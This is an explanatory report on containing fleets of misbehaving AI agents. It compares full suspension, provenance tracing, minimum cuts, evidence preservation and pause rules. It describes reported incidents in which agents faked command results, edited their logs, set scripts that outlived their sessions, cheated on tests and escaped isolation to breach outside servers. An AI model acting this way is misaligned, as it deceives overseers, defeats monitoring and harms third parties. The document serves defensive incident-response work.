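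In an ordinary software incident, engineers can repeat the input that caused the failure, find and fix the defect, and confirm that the same input no longer causes the failure. An AI model may respond differently to the same input the next day. The failure may also come from a combination of the model's training data, later adjustments, what the user wrote and what the system looked up. An investigation might narrow down these factors without finding a single defect. Microsoft therefore advises against delaying the response until the cause is certain.

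Engineers may never fully diagnose a misbehaving fleet. This strengthens the case for containing it early, but also makes it harder to justify keeping the fleet suspended until they have found a single cause.

A single successful test is also weaker evidence that a repair worked than it used to be. If a faulty agent deletes files in one run out of ten, it has a 35% chance of deleting nothing in ten runs. Microsoft recommends testing under varied conditions and monitoring for a period after each repair. It considers lists of blocked inputs useful in an emergency but a poor permanent solution, because adversaries adapt.

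Investigators may also lack evidence. Ordinary security logs record events such as logins, network traffic and file changes, but they may miss a change in what a model produces. Many AI systems also keep few records to protect users' privacy, which makes it harder to find out later what data a model used. Microsoft wants companies to settle this conflict between privacy and investigation before an incident. TechInformed's *Microsoft playbook makes AI incident response a telemetry problem* reports that Microsoft published a playbook in June 2026 to help investigators reconstruct what happened inside its own AI services.

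Microsoft has a lot of experience, but its advice includes no figures on how often early containment worked or what losses it caused. Its examples of containment are also fairly mild: disabling a feature, filtering content or slowing access. It mentions autonomous agents only as a development that responders must prepare for. The advice therefore supports acting before the cause is clear, but it does not recommend suspending a whole fleet.

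### The stops that nobody writes up

The three cases support stopping a system before anyone can explain the fault, as long as the stop covers everywhere the fault might be. Knight's engineers didn't know which code was sending the orders, but every order went through a connection they could have cut. CISA's order worked less well for agencies the intruders had entered by another route.

The cases are weaker evidence for full suspension. CISA told agencies to switch off one product, not their entire networks, and Knight could have disconnected one router without closing the firm. Colonial came closest to full suspension because its whole pipeline stopped.

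How these cases came to be known also limits what they can show. The SEC investigated Knight because the loss was enormous. If an engineer had disconnected the router after ten seconds, there would probably have been no official report. There would probably also be none if a firm disconnected its router because of a false alarm, or kept trading through one and lost nothing. NIST says that learning from incidents is the part of incident response that organisations most often omit, and that small incidents need only limited analysis afterwards. Needless stops are therefore likely to be poorly documented.

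The record leaves out early stops that failed and the many times that waiting did no harm, so it makes stopping early look better than it is and waiting look worse. CISA's list of unaffected Orion versions is a rare public sign that a stop was partly unnecessary, but CISA did not add up the losses from the unnecessary part.

In the earlier cost example, suspending the fleet during a test saved money only with up to two false alarms per real incident. With a loss as large as Knight's, an early stop could pay off even with far more false alarms. Suppose 100 firms get an alarm like Knight's and 95 of the alarms are false (an invented rate). If all the firms keep trading, 95 lose nothing and five lose $460 million each, an average of $23 million per alarm. Stopping at once would be cheaper on average if each stop cost less than that. The three cases show how large the loss from a real incident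 can be, but an operator also needs to know the share of alarms that are false and the cost of a needless stop. Official reports on disasters contain neither figure.

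## What does suspending the whole fleet protect, and what does it destroy?

The damage from a needless stop depends on what the agents were doing and how the operators stop them. A company that suspends 1,000 agents for an hour loses an hour of their work. If the stop goes badly, the company also loses track of half-finished payments and wipes the records that would have explained the fault.

### Why a full stop needs no diagnosis

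A full suspension works whether the misbehavior spreads from agent to agent or has a common cause, and it also stops any affected agents the alarm missed. It gives engineers time to look for the cause without more agents starting to misbehave.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* recommends containing an AI system through the infrastructure it needs to operate, such as data centres, networks and power. An agent in a company's fleet also needs valid logins and access to the language model, so cutting these off can stop it whatever is causing it to misbehave. The paper adds that a response should still work when detection and verification are poor, partly because some incidents may move faster than people can decide.

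Cutting off access to the model is often the most convenient way to suspend a fleet. An agent has to send the model a request before each new decision, so an operator who blocks those requests can halt agents without knowing where they are running. This works only if the operator or its supplier controls the servers that run the model.

The paper gives less support to an immediate full stop than this might suggest. It is a conceptual framework for catastrophes, in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Its choice of measure also depends on whether control was lost by accident or because an AI system is deliberately resisting. For accidents, it proposes automatic "circuit breakers" modelled on stock-trading halts and emergency shutdowns of nuclear reactors. Against a system that resists, it proposes escalating measures, starting with closer monitoring and the isolation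 of particular systems. Even this approach therefore requires the operator to make a rough diagnosis before choosing a measure.

The paper also says that a circuit breaker should leave the AI disconnected if the breaker fails. That is sensible for agents that tidy files, but if the agents dispatch ambulances, a faulty breaker would cut off the service.

### What a complete stop includes

A full suspension protects against both routes only if it is complete, and killing 1,000 running agents may not be enough. A scheduler may start a new batch at noon. Long tasks often save their progress so they can resume after a crash, and the supervising program may treat a killed agent as a crashed one and restart it from its last saved point, with the bad advice still in its memory. Operators therefore have to stop the schedulers and supervising programs before they stop the agents.

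Agents can also start programs that keep running after they shut down. Wijk and colleagues describe "trip-wires" that agents in the Hugging Face incident set for the program that scored their tests. A trip-wire was a small script that waited until something read a particular file, then posted a message to the board, and it could do this after the agent had submitted its work and shut down. Blocking requests to the model would not have stopped such a script, which no longer needed the model.

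Some of the systems that have to be stopped may belong to other companies. The same agents could run code in a test environment rented by a customer of Modal, a cloud provider. OpenAI could not simply switch that environment off, and Hugging Face contacted Modal to have the agents locked out.

A suspension can still miss forgotten copies, which may be running in a test system, in a second data centre or under another model's name, like the version that OpenAI found on July 29. Even stopping every copy of one model doesn't prevent other models from using what its agents left behind. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents that reused old security keys on July 19 were in a separate test and ran on an internal model from the same family as Astra, which OpenAI had not yet released.

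No single switch covers all of this:

| Measure | What it stops | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stop schedulers and supervisors | New and restarted agents | Agents that are already running |
| Block requests to the model | New decisions by any agent that uses it | Scripts already running and commands already sent |
| Freeze or kill the agents' containers | The agents and any scripts inside | Programs on other machines |
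| Revoke logins | Later use of those logins, wherever the agent is | Logins nobody knows about |
| Cut the outside network | Traffic to other companies | Damage inside the company's own network |

Operators can partly check whether the suspension worked by watching the model's servers for requests from the fleet. If requests keep arriving, a copy is still running somewhere. An absence of requests is weaker evidence, because scripts can run without calling the model and some agents may be waiting for a set time.

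*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* describes a more extreme, hypothetical case in which an AI system hides copies of itself on consumer devices, along with a program that reads the news and restarts the system once the authorities relax. That would take far more planning than the agents at OpenAI showed, and a scheduler that nobody remembered to turn off is a more likely problem.

### What else stops with the agents

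The most visible loss is the service. Customers wait, and staff who relied on the agents have to do the work by hand or leave it undone. This loss mostly ends when the fleet restarts.

Suspending the fleet can leave work half-finished and hard to put right. An agent that books travel might have charged a customer's card but not yet reserved the seat. If the operator kills the agent then, the customer has paid for nothing. If a new agent takes over without knowing about the charge, the customer may pay twice. Programmers can design a transaction so that it either completes or cancels itself, but that is difficult when a task involves an airline, a bank and a hotel that have no shared way to undo it.

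In *MI9*, a framework for supervising agents while they work, Wang, Singhal and colleagues (2025) make the harm done by interrupting an agent a central objection to abrupt stops. They wrote it at the bank Barclays and draw their examples from trading. Stopping an agent after it makes one trade but before it makes a second to offset the risk leaves the bank exposed to price changes. Blocking an agent that monitors risk could leave a whole trading desk unsupervised. They also warn that abrupt termination can corrupt an agent's internal state or set off unexpected recovery behaviour.

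They therefore propose four milder levels of containment:

- Operators watch the agent more closely and require human approval for high-risk decisions.
- The agent finishes its current task but cannot make new plans until somebody has reviewed it.
- The agent loses access to some tools, or keeps only a read-only version of them.
- The agent continues in a controlled environment where its tools return realistic but fake results.

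Termination is for critical violations that these measures fail to control.

Wang and colleagues did not test whether abrupt termination does this damage. They evaluated MI9 on 1,033 synthetic scenarios, using language models to write the agents' records and judge the results. They measured how well the framework detects, explains and blocks violations, but did not compare abrupt stops with gradual ones or count corrupted files or abandoned tasks. Their argument is plausible, but we can't tell from their work how often a sudden stop does harm or how much.

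The evaluation is also a reason not to rely on the milder measures alone. MI9 detected 99.8% of the violations but blocked only about 58% of attempts while they were under way, and that was in a simulation its designers had built. Knight Capital's router is a counterexample from the same industry. Stopping it suddenly might have left some trades incomplete, but because nobody stopped it, the firm built up a huge unwanted position.

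Losing oversight is a serious problem for AI companies because they increasingly use AI models to supervise other AI models. According to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI extended this monitoring after the Hugging Face incident. If the monitors run on the same model as the agents, an operator who blocks all requests to that model also turns off the monitoring. But exempting the monitors is risky when the cause is unknown, because it might be a tendency from training that the monitors share. Operators could avoid this choice by using a monitor that runs on a different model, or simple alarms that need no model.

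Suspending the whole fleet can even slow the diagnosis. Wijk and colleagues say they could not have done a similar investigation in the available time without AI assistance, because there was too much to read. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. If OpenAI had suspended every use of that model, they would have needed a different one.

### Killing an agent or freezing it

Operators can stop an agent in ways that look identical to a customer but leave very different evidence. The language model usually runs on separate servers, so killing an agent doesn't affect the model. The agent's program holds the text it has read and written, the results of its commands and the state of any helper programs it started. When the operator kills that program, the computer reclaims its memory, and anything the program hadn't saved elsewhere is lost.

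Suspension also cuts live connections, which show which machines the agent was communicating with at that moment and could reveal another agent or an outside server that does not appear in any log. Many systems also delete a program's container, the isolated space where it runs with its own files, once the program ends. If an agent saved a copy of another agent's advice there, the proof that the misbehavior spread between them may be deleted too.

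*Freezing* a process means giving it no more processor time while keeping its memory in place. The agent can't take another step, but engineers can still examine that memory. A *snapshot* is a copy of the memory and the agent's files in permanent storage. The copy survives even if the machine fails or somebody later kills the agent.

Freezing an agent doesn't recall a command it has already sent to a database. Services connected to the agent may time out within minutes, and if it has locked a file, it can block healthy programs. Customers also lose service, just as they would if the fleet were killed.

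Whichever method operators use, they can't see what the agents would have done next, such as whether agents that never opened the notes would also have begun deleting files. The Hugging Face records have a gap of this kind. Many of the agents stopped together on July 12, probably before they could finish cheating on their tests, and Wijk and colleagues don't know whether they would have succeeded.

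A snapshot restores some of this chance, because engineers can later run copies from the same moment with and without the notes. The copies won't reproduce the original exactly, since the outside world will have changed.

### An order for saving the records

*Guidelines for Evidence Collection and Archiving* (RFC 3227; Brezinski and Killalea, 2002) ranks computer evidence by how quickly it disappears, so that investigators know what to save first. The processor's registers and cache come first, then memory and the system's tables of running processes and network routes. Temporary files, disks and logs on other machines follow. The network layout and archived backups come last.

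The guidelines advise against shutting a machine down before collecting the evidence. If the only choices were to leave agents running or kill them, following that advice would let agents that are deleting files continue while the evidence was collected. Freezing the agents makes the advice much easier to follow. The guidelines predate AI agents and modern containers, so the following sequence adapts them.

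1. Stop the schedulers and supervisors, and turn off any automatic clean-up that deletes containers or old logs.
2. Freeze the agents, starting with those the alarm has flagged, and make shared stores such as the notes folder read-only.
3. Record each agent's running processes and live connections, then cut its network access.
4. Copy the agents' memory, including the text each one was working from.
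5. Copy the temporary files in the containers.
6. Copy the disks and the shared stores, with the times at which each entry appeared.
7. Collect the logs held elsewhere, such as requests to the model, logins and network traffic.
8. Save the settings: the model version, the standing instructions, the permissions and the task queue.
9. Note any difference between the machines' clocks, compute checksums (short codes that reveal later changes to a file), and keep the copies where no agent can write.

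Freezing comes before disconnection because, as Brezinski and Killalea point out, some malicious programs wipe evidence when they detect that they have lost the network. A frozen program can't detect the loss, although a program on another machine still could.

They also say that investigators shouldn't trust the programs on an affected machine, and this applies to agents too. During the Hugging Face attack, agents learned to replace the process that handled their commands with a fake one. In one test, a command that should have printed "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST". An engineer who asked for a list of files through that process could have received a false list, so the copying tools should run from outside the agents' containers.

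Copying need not take long if many agents are copied at once. If one snapshot took 30 seconds, copying 1,000 agents one after another would take more than eight hours, while copying 50 at a time would take ten minutes. At the earlier example's prices, ten minutes of suspension costs about $6,700. Few engineers could improvise these nine steps at night, and Brezinski and Killalea recommend automating the procedure where possible and testing it in advance.

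If there isn't time to copy every agent, operators should copy the flagged ones first and then a random sample of the healthy ones. Without copies of healthy agents for comparison, nobody can check whether the misbehaving ones had read anything unusual. Because the copies will contain customers' data and working passwords, operators have to restrict access to them. If the harm is severe and the system can't freeze agents, killing them is still right. Brezinski and Killalea did not intend administrators to follow their rules rigidly.

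### What the Hugging Face investigators had to work with

The Hugging Face investigation gives a rare look at which evidence survives a large incident. Wijk and colleagues had OpenAI's July 20 copy of the agents' main message board, which contained about 1.2 million entries, mostly fragments of files. They also had transcripts of about 1,300 agents, including the agents' written reasoning.

They began with about 80 transcripts and soon had about 285, which covered only around 30% of the relevant activity. OpenAI supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts for their third visit in mid-August, some of which they already had. To check how complete the larger set was, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent behind each. They found the exact action for 93, and the likely agent but not the action for another six. They concluded they had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

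| What was missing or unreliable | Cause | Did containment cause it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Messages on the board before July 6 | OpenAI moved to a fresh copy of the package store | Yes, as part of the repair |
| Any chance to question the internal research model | OpenAI deactivated and encrypted it and barred researchers from using it | Yes |
| About 3 to 4% of the agents' activity after they found the board | Containers reset during the tests | No |
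| The ends of some transcripts | Unknown | Unknown |
| The exact time of each action | The transcripts did not include it, and OpenAI said it could not reconstruct it in time | No |
| Some command results in about 7% of transcripts | Agents falsified them | No |
| Possibly some messages on the board | Agents had the access to delete them by July 19 | No |

Containment accounts for only two of these gaps. OpenAI says its switch to a new package store erased the early messages. The more important loss is access to the research model. Wijk and colleagues could not run it with and without a message board, an experiment that might show whether the misbehavior spread from agent to agent or had a common cause. OpenAI says its own researchers couldn't use the model either. It reports that it encrypted the model rather than deleting it, so someone could in principle run the experiment later.

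Several of the other gaps arose because agents were still running. At least 96 transcripts contain faked command results, although all the ones Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious tests. At least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. By July 19, the day before OpenAI copied the message board, agents also had administrator rights over the machines that held it. Wijk and colleagues think agents probably didn't alter the board in any important way, but they can't rule it out. An operator who lets agents run to learn more may therefore end up with records that the agents have changed.

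The transcripts survived because OpenAI recorded them outside the agents' containers. Agents found and edited logs inside their containers, but this had no effect on the real transcripts. If a fleet's only logs were stored where the agents could reach them, the same edits would destroy evidence, and killing the agents could then destroy the rest.

### The known costs

Outside experts told Fortune in early August that OpenAI had probably spent between $4 million and $15 million on computing power to investigate the attack, though Forlini notes that the total is unknown. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models in six days. OpenAI (2026) also worked with outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, whose fees would be extra. OpenAI would have faced many of these investigation costs without suspending anything.

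The cost of the stopped research is harder to estimate, and Forlini gives no dollar figure for it. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks, and on August 18 its largest planned training runs of one kind were still on hold. Smaller runs, other research and product work continued. The attack did not cause all of the delay, because OpenAI had meanwhile concluded that Astra posed a critical cybersecurity risk, and its internal rules called for a pause at that level.

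OpenAI expects its new safeguards to add an average of 20% to the computing needed for some parts of training. This extra computing is still needed after a suspension ends. OpenAI told reporters that the safeguards were not a direct reaction to the attack.

These figures don't measure what a company would lose by suspending agents that serve customers. OpenAI stopped tests, training runs and a model that only a few of its staff used, so no customer was charged for a ticket and then left without one.

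## How well can targeted containment work without a diagnosis?

When an alarm shows 20 of 1,000 agents deleting files, most of the other 980 may be working normally, and a full suspension stops them too. Operators could spare them if they knew which agents the fault had reached, even without knowing why the first agent went wrong. With a good provenance record, they could look up which agents had read the first agent's output, stop those and leave the rest running.

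There is good reason to suspect any agent that has read another agent's bad output, because agents tend to believe one another. In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) studied more than 2,500 runs in which agents worked with other agents, often on behalf of different people or companies. They found no case of an agent going back to a source to check another agent's factual claim. When one agent wrongly reported that it had no access to something, the others accepted this and stopped trying.

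### How Airlock follows a bad output

Airlock is the system behind the smart-home test described earlier, in which rejecting a faulty schedule at its source failed because another agent had already read it. Zhan and colleagues designed Airlock to find and restrict such agents in five steps while the others keep working.

1. **Record.** A supervising program on each computer carries every message, file and outside action. Agents hold no passwords of their own, so they have to go through it. The program logs which agent received which output and when. If an agent doesn't declare which inputs it used, the log counts everything it received.
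2. **Trace forward.** An alert names a faulty output. The controller marks every agent that read it, everything those agents produced afterwards, every agent that read that, and so on. Anything an agent wrote before it read the faulty output stays unmarked.
3. **Quarantine.** By default, Airlock pauses every marked agent and holds its outputs and pending commands.
4. **Cut.** Alternatively, it lets marked agents continue and looks for the cheapest restrictions that keep them from dangerous actions, such as commands to a device.
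5. **Confirm.** Agents keep working while the controller calculates, so it can impose extra temporary restrictions. It lifts them only after every computer has confirmed its orders and the logs have caught up.

Airlock takes these same steps whatever caused the fault, whether a misread chart, an outdated file or a malicious web page.

A simpler method is to stop every agent that depends on the faulty one, whether or not it has read any bad output. *Recursive Governance* (2026) gives an example with 17 agents in which one fails and the method blocks the six downstream of it, including one that also takes input from a healthy agent. The method needs only a map of which agents depend on which, but it can stop agents that the bad output has not reached.

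### A minimum cut with five agents

A *minimum cut* is the set of links with the lowest total weight whose removal leaves no path from a starting point to an endpoint. For Airlock, the starting point is the bad output and the endpoint is the dangerous action.

Suppose a planner, a coder, a tester, a reporter and a cleaner work together, and only the coder and the cleaner may delete files. The planner wrongly instructs the others to delete old archives. When the alert comes, the coder and the tester have read the instruction, and the reporter has read the tester's notes. The cleaner takes requests from the coder and the tester but hasn't received one yet.

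The instruction can now lead to a deletion in three ways. The coder can delete files, the coder can ask the cleaner to do it, or the tester can ask the cleaner. Removing the coder's permission to delete costs $10 an hour in lost work. Removing the cleaner's permission costs $40 an hour, because deleting files is most of its job. Holding the coder's messages to the cleaner costs $15 an hour, and holding the tester's messages to the cleaner costs $12.

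| Measures | Do they block every path? | Cost per hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Remove the coder's permission | No, the cleaner can still delete files | $10 |
| Remove both agents' permission | Yes | $50 |
| Remove the coder's permission and hold both agents' messages to the cleaner | Yes | $37 |
| Quarantine the planner, coder, tester and reporter | Yes | $170 |

The third row is the minimum cut. If the alert came after the cleaner had read a request, holding messages would no longer be enough, and the cheapest cut would be removing both permissions, which would cost $50.

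The cut interrupts much less work than quarantine because the coder, the tester and the reporter keep working with the bad instruction in memory. They can't get anything deleted, but the reporter may repeat the instruction in its next summary.

Airlock also counts a restriction only if, by its estimate, the restriction will take effect before the action it should prevent. Timing matters because an order to the busiest computer in the main tests could take 2.3 seconds to get through.

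### The smart-home test

The smart-home test compared Airlock with simpler measures. The table shows averages over five runs in which the alert came 15 seconds after the household assistant started work. By then the assistant had read the faulty schedule. The automation agent never read the schedule.

| Measure | Wrong lamp commands after the alert | Assistant's answers based on the bad schedule | Automation agent's commands |
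| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 13 | 33 | 10 |
| Reject the schedule at its source | 13 | 33 | 10 |
| Block the planner's future messages | 11 | 33 | 10 |
| Stop the planner's team | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Block all device commands | 0 | 33 | 0 |
| Airlock's quarantine | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Airlock's minimum cut | 0 | 32.6 | 10 |

Both versions of Airlock stopped the wrong commands and kept the automation running. But stopping the planner's team did exactly as well as Airlock's quarantine, and both measures ended the assistant's service. So in this test, tracing was no better than knowing which agents worked together.

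The minimum cut kept the assistant answering, but every answer was wrong because the bad schedule was already in its memory. Whether wrong answers are better than none depends on what people do with them. Zhan and colleagues show in a simulation with an early alert that the result depends on how the operators value wrong answers. When wrong answers counted as worthless, the minimum cut kept the assistant from reading the schedule in all 120 runs, and the assistant answered every question correctly. When wrong answers counted as useful work, the minimum cut let through 13,556 of them.

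A second test supports the minimum cut more strongly. Language-model agents prepared three meeting rooms from a shared calendar in which one booking was wrong, while an assistant answered six questions about the day's schedule. When the top-level planner read the wrong booking, quarantine left all six questions unanswered. With the minimum cut, the assistant answered five correctly and got only the one about the affected room wrong. Neither method let a wrong lamp command or room announcement through after the alert.

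### How much healthy work survives

The full evaluation consists of 1,832 runs on a test network, 161 runs of the meeting-room test and 24,266 simulation records. The main comparison of containment strategies used 54 runs with seven agents on three sites, and Airlock let no harmful action through after the alert in any of them.

| Measure | Runs with no harmful action after the alert | Healthy work kept (median) |
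| --- | --- | --- |
| Reject the output at its source | 3 of 54 | 100% |
| Stop the flagged agent's team | 15 of 54 | 99% |
| Stop all tasks downstream of the source | 54 of 54 | 38% |
| Block all dangerous actions | 54 of 54 | 65% |
| Airlock's quarantine | 54 of 54 | 83% |
| Airlock's minimum cut | 54 of 54 | 100% |

Stopping the team worked in the smart home but usually failed here, because the fault had spread to agents in other teams. Relying on a map of which agents depend on which (third row) kept less than half as much healthy work as stopping only the agents that the record linked to the fault.

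The advantage of the minimum cut over quarantine is less certain than it looks in the table. Across 48 matched runs, the minimum cut kept an average of only 4.3 percentage points more work, a difference that could be due to chance. It was clearly better in ten runs where affected agents constantly took unplanned actions and started new tasks, keeping all the healthy work while quarantine kept 54%.

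The same team built and tested Airlock. They published the underlying agent runtime's code and recorded their predictions before each set of tests, though only in their own log. Several predictions failed, including one that the minimum cut would contain more runs than a simpler version that held only affected files and actions. Most of the test-network runs used scripted programs instead of language models, which made the comparisons fair but removed much of the unpredictability of real agents.

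Fleet size is a more immediate problem. With 63 agents, the logs reached the controller tens of seconds late, and only one of 22 runs was free of harmful actions after the alert. The controller never wrongly reported that it had contained the fault, but it couldn't stop agents before it learned what they had read. Zhan and colleagues think splitting up the log collection would help, but until someone shows that it does, there is little reason to expect Airlock to work on a fleet of 1,000.

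### What Airlock takes for granted

Airlock's safety guarantee depends on four assumptions. Every channel and outside action must go through the supervising programs. The controller, those programs and their logs must be trustworthy. The faulty agents must not adapt to evade the controls. And the alert must identify where the fault began.

Zhan and colleagues use the attack on Hugging Face to show why such a system is needed, but the attack would have violated at least two of these assumptions, because the agents looked for ways around their restrictions and some faked the results of their commands. Airlock's tests therefore provide little evidence of how well it would have worked against them.

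Suppose the log shows 200 agents reading the notes folder. Another ten saw the same advice in folder names on a package server, but the log records this as ordinary software installation. Quarantine stops the 200, while the other ten go on deleting files and can pass the advice to agents that have never opened the notes.

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), a preliminary paper by two Federal Reserve economists writing in their own name, models harm that spreads between agents both through technical links, such as shared logins, and through messages that persuade an agent to act. If each affected agent affects 0.8 others through technical links and 0.4 through messages, neither channel alone can sustain an outbreak. Together they produce 1.2 new cases per affected agent, so the harm can spread widely.

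If messages alone produce 1.5 new cases per agent, an outbreak that takes hold will reach at least 58% of a large fleet, however finely the operators divide its technical links. The model assumes random contacts. The 1.2 figure also depends on the assumption that an agent persuaded by a message then spreads harm through both channels. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that if such an agent could spread harm only through further messages, the first outbreak would die out.

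Tracing can also mark too many agents, because the record shows what an agent received, which may not have influenced it. In a trial with three coding agents, an outdated document led to three stale entries, but Airlock marked 11 of the 22 entries on a shared message board. If nearly every agent in a fleet has read the same notes folder, quarantine can become almost a full suspension.

Even a complete record can be misleading. Shekkizhar and colleagues found that final reports sometimes don't correctly identify whose instructions led to an action. A message log would show who read such a report, but not necessarily where its claims came from.

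### When the alert shows only a symptom

In the main tests, the experimenters had planted the faulty output, so the alert specified which output was faulty. An operator who sees deleted files knows only the symptom, not which output caused it.

Airlock can then trace backwards through everything the misbehaving agent had read. In a simulation, this ranked the true origin first in 37% of cases and among the top three in 97%. Zhan and colleagues also did 36 runs on their test network in which Airlock received one such alert and started containment from its top-ranked suspect. In every run, that suspect was the agent showing the symptom, and the true origin ranked second.

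Starting from the symptom was enough in 27 of the 36 runs. The nine failures were all the runs of one workflow, in which a planner at the top had issued a faulty plan to every agent below it. Airlock contained the agents downstream of the symptom, but agents on other branches kept following the same plan. This is a small-scale example of several agents misbehaving from a shared cause.

Airlock could start from all the likely causes at once, but that would stop more healthy agents. It could also compare the misbehaving agents with healthy ones. If all 20 agents that deleted files had read the same task description and the healthy ones had not, the description would become the most likely cause. Airlock could then trace forward from it to find every other agent that had received it.

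A provenance record can therefore deal with a common cause that the agents read, such as a bad instruction, but not with a tendency from training. Two agents with the same tendency may delete files without having read anything in common, in which case there is no faulty output to trace from.

Other automated methods also often miss the origin of a failure. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) compares ten existing methods and a new one on two sets of failed runs. In each run, experts had identified the first error whose correction would have saved the task. The best methods identified the right agent in 74% of runs in one set and 69% in the other, but the exact step in only 33% and 50%. These were ordinary failed tasks, and the test assumes that one agent made the decisive error, which may not be true if a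 fault in the shared model caused the failure.

### Cuts by task, permission, model and network

Operators can also choose what to restrict without tracing who read what.

| What operators restrict | Effect on contagion | Effect on a common cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A batch of tasks | Stops affected agents working on the batch; others can still spread the behaviour | Stops a faulty batch, but not a bad update or a trained tendency |
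| Permission to use a tool | Prevents harm through that tool; the advice can still spread | Prevents harm through that tool, whatever the trigger |
| A model version | Stops affected agents on that version; messages may still influence others | Stops a fault in that version, but not a faulty task |
| Outside network access | Protects other companies; spread and damage inside continue | Protects other companies, whatever the trigger |

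Stopping a batch of tasks is the right choice if the batch is at fault, but a cancelled task may not stop at once. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) tested the controls in current software for building agents and found that an action could still take effect after the operator had seen the cancellation, and that some actions went through after the software had reported a timeout. An operator who cancels 20 file-deletion tasks should therefore also check the files.

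Withdrawing a model version helps against a bad update or a harmful habit from training. Nagaraj and Lee show that such faults need their own response because one fault can affect every agent that depends on the same model, so adding more agents doesn't spread the risk. But withdrawing the version may not end contagion. Unlike a technical exploit, which often works only against a particular program, a persuasive message could also work on an agent that runs on a different model. Nagaraj and Lee leave open how often this happens.

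Tool permissions and network access are the most useful restrictions when the cause is unknown, because they block the harmful action itself.

In the earlier cost example, suppose that revoking all 1,000 agents' permission to delete files loses $10 of work per agent per hour, or $40,000 until the repair. If this stops all the harm, the total cost is $40,000 whichever cause is the real one. By comparison, the expected cost at even odds was $140,000 for cutting the shared channel and $160,000 for suspending the fleet.

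The agents might get around the restriction, for example by overwriting files instead of deleting them. If they still do a fifth of the damage, the expected cost rises to about $82,000. Removing the permission is still cheaper than cutting the channel as long as it prevents more than about 52% of the damage.

Removing a dangerous permission from every agent works only if the agents can do most of their useful work without it. A coding agent can usually manage for four hours without deleting files. But a trading agent can't work without permission to trade, so removing that permission amounts to suspending the agent. Removing the permission from only some agents would require the operator to know which ones the fault had affected.

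Network restrictions can also leave agents a way out if the operator blocks the obvious route to the internet but forgets the service that supplies the agents' software. OpenAI's agents got out through that service.

### Similar incidents with different causes

During security tests in 2026, agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google entered the systems of real organisations. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (Raftari, 2026) compares the three incidents and finds that they came about in different ways, although they looked much alike from outside.

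OpenAI's agents broke out of their isolation and shared what they had learned. Anthropic's had live internet access because of a mistake in another company's test environment, although their instructions described an offline simulation. Google's Gemini also had unintended internet access. It guessed a password in one case and used publicly exposed logins in two others. According to Google, it stopped in all three cases, but only after getting in.

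Suppose an operator at Anthropic had assumed the problem was the same as at OpenAI and closed every channel between agents. The internet connection would still have been open, and any agent told to attack a simulated target could still have reached a real one. Withdrawing one model would not have been enough either, because the first three incidents Anthropic disclosed involved several models.

Raftari warns that when investigators use AI to help them respond to an incident, a plausible but wrong AI-written summary can lead them to blame the wrong cause and fix the wrong thing. People can make the same mistake without AI, as Knight Capital's engineers did when they removed the working code.

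A search of the records can also mislead if some of them are missing. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test sessions and at first missed a fourth incident, from January, because the review omitted the sessions where it occurred. An operator who searched similarly incomplete records for agents that had read a bad note might wrongly conclude that the rest of the fleet was safe.

Raftari relied on public reports, and what is known about Gemini comes mainly from statements to journalists. Raftari proposes giving each run its own logins and storage, and enforcing network limits from outside the systems that agents can control, but has not tested either measure. Still, the comparison suggests blocking outside network access first when the cause is unclear. That would probably have protected the other organisations in all three cases, though at OpenAI the block would also have had to cover the package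 store. Closing the agents' message board could have helped only at OpenAI.

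## Who should be able to stop the fleet, and on what signal?

Operators can block outside network access quickly only if someone on duty has the authority to do it and knows which signals call for it. OpenAI's on-call staff received the alert on June 27 but let the run continue. The company has since adopted a rule for alerts that staff cannot explain away.

### The 30-minute rule

The rule first appeared in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, posted on August 18, 2026. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it writes and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions and written reasoning. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it sends a top-priority alert to the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can conclusively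 show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

On June 27 the run continued because nobody made a strong enough case for stopping it. The new rule moves the burden of proof to the people who want to continue, who have half an hour to make their case. Not knowing whether the behaviour is spreading between agents or has a common cause is a reason to pause. The rule also spares a junior engineer at three in the morning from having to justify halting an expensive run on a suspicion.

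The rule's effect depends on what OpenAI means by a false alert, which it does not specify. The alert on June 27 was accurate, but staff could have called it false because scanning is normal in a hacking test. If any innocent explanation is enough to dismiss an alert, the same people could make the same decision again, only faster. If staff must instead show that the agents stayed within the limits of their test, the message board alone would have required a pause.

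The rule also leaves open how much to pause. "The activity" could be one run, every run of the same test or every agent on the same model. The rule applies only where the monitoring runs, which in August meant training and tests with tools for models at least as capable as Sol, and all use of Astra with tools.

### From concern to pause

OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting the activity. Staff then have another 30 minutes before they have to pause anything, so up to an hour can pass after detection. The total delay is longer if the system detects the activity late or if stopping the agents takes time.

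The attack on Hugging Face offers a way to judge that hour. OpenAI lists these events for July 11:

| Time (UTC) | What the agents did |
| --- | --- |
| 03:12 | Prepared a file to make a Hugging Face server reveal its secrets |
| 04:35 | Uploaded the file |
| 04:38 | Obtained confidential data from the server |
| 05:04 | Posted Hugging Face credentials on the message board |
| 16:07 | Ran their first command on a Hugging Face server |

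If the monitor had detected the work on the file at 03:12, staff would have had to pause the fleet by 04:12, 23 minutes before the upload. If it had detected only the upload, the deadline would have been 05:35. By then the agents would have had the data for nearly an hour and other agents could have read the credentials, but the first command was still more than ten hours away. A one-hour limit is therefore short enough to prevent most of an attack like this one, though not necessarily the first leak.

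The rule would have made a larger difference on July 19 if the alert at 12:03 had counted as top priority. Staff would have had to pause by 12:33, about five hours before they began to stop the runs.

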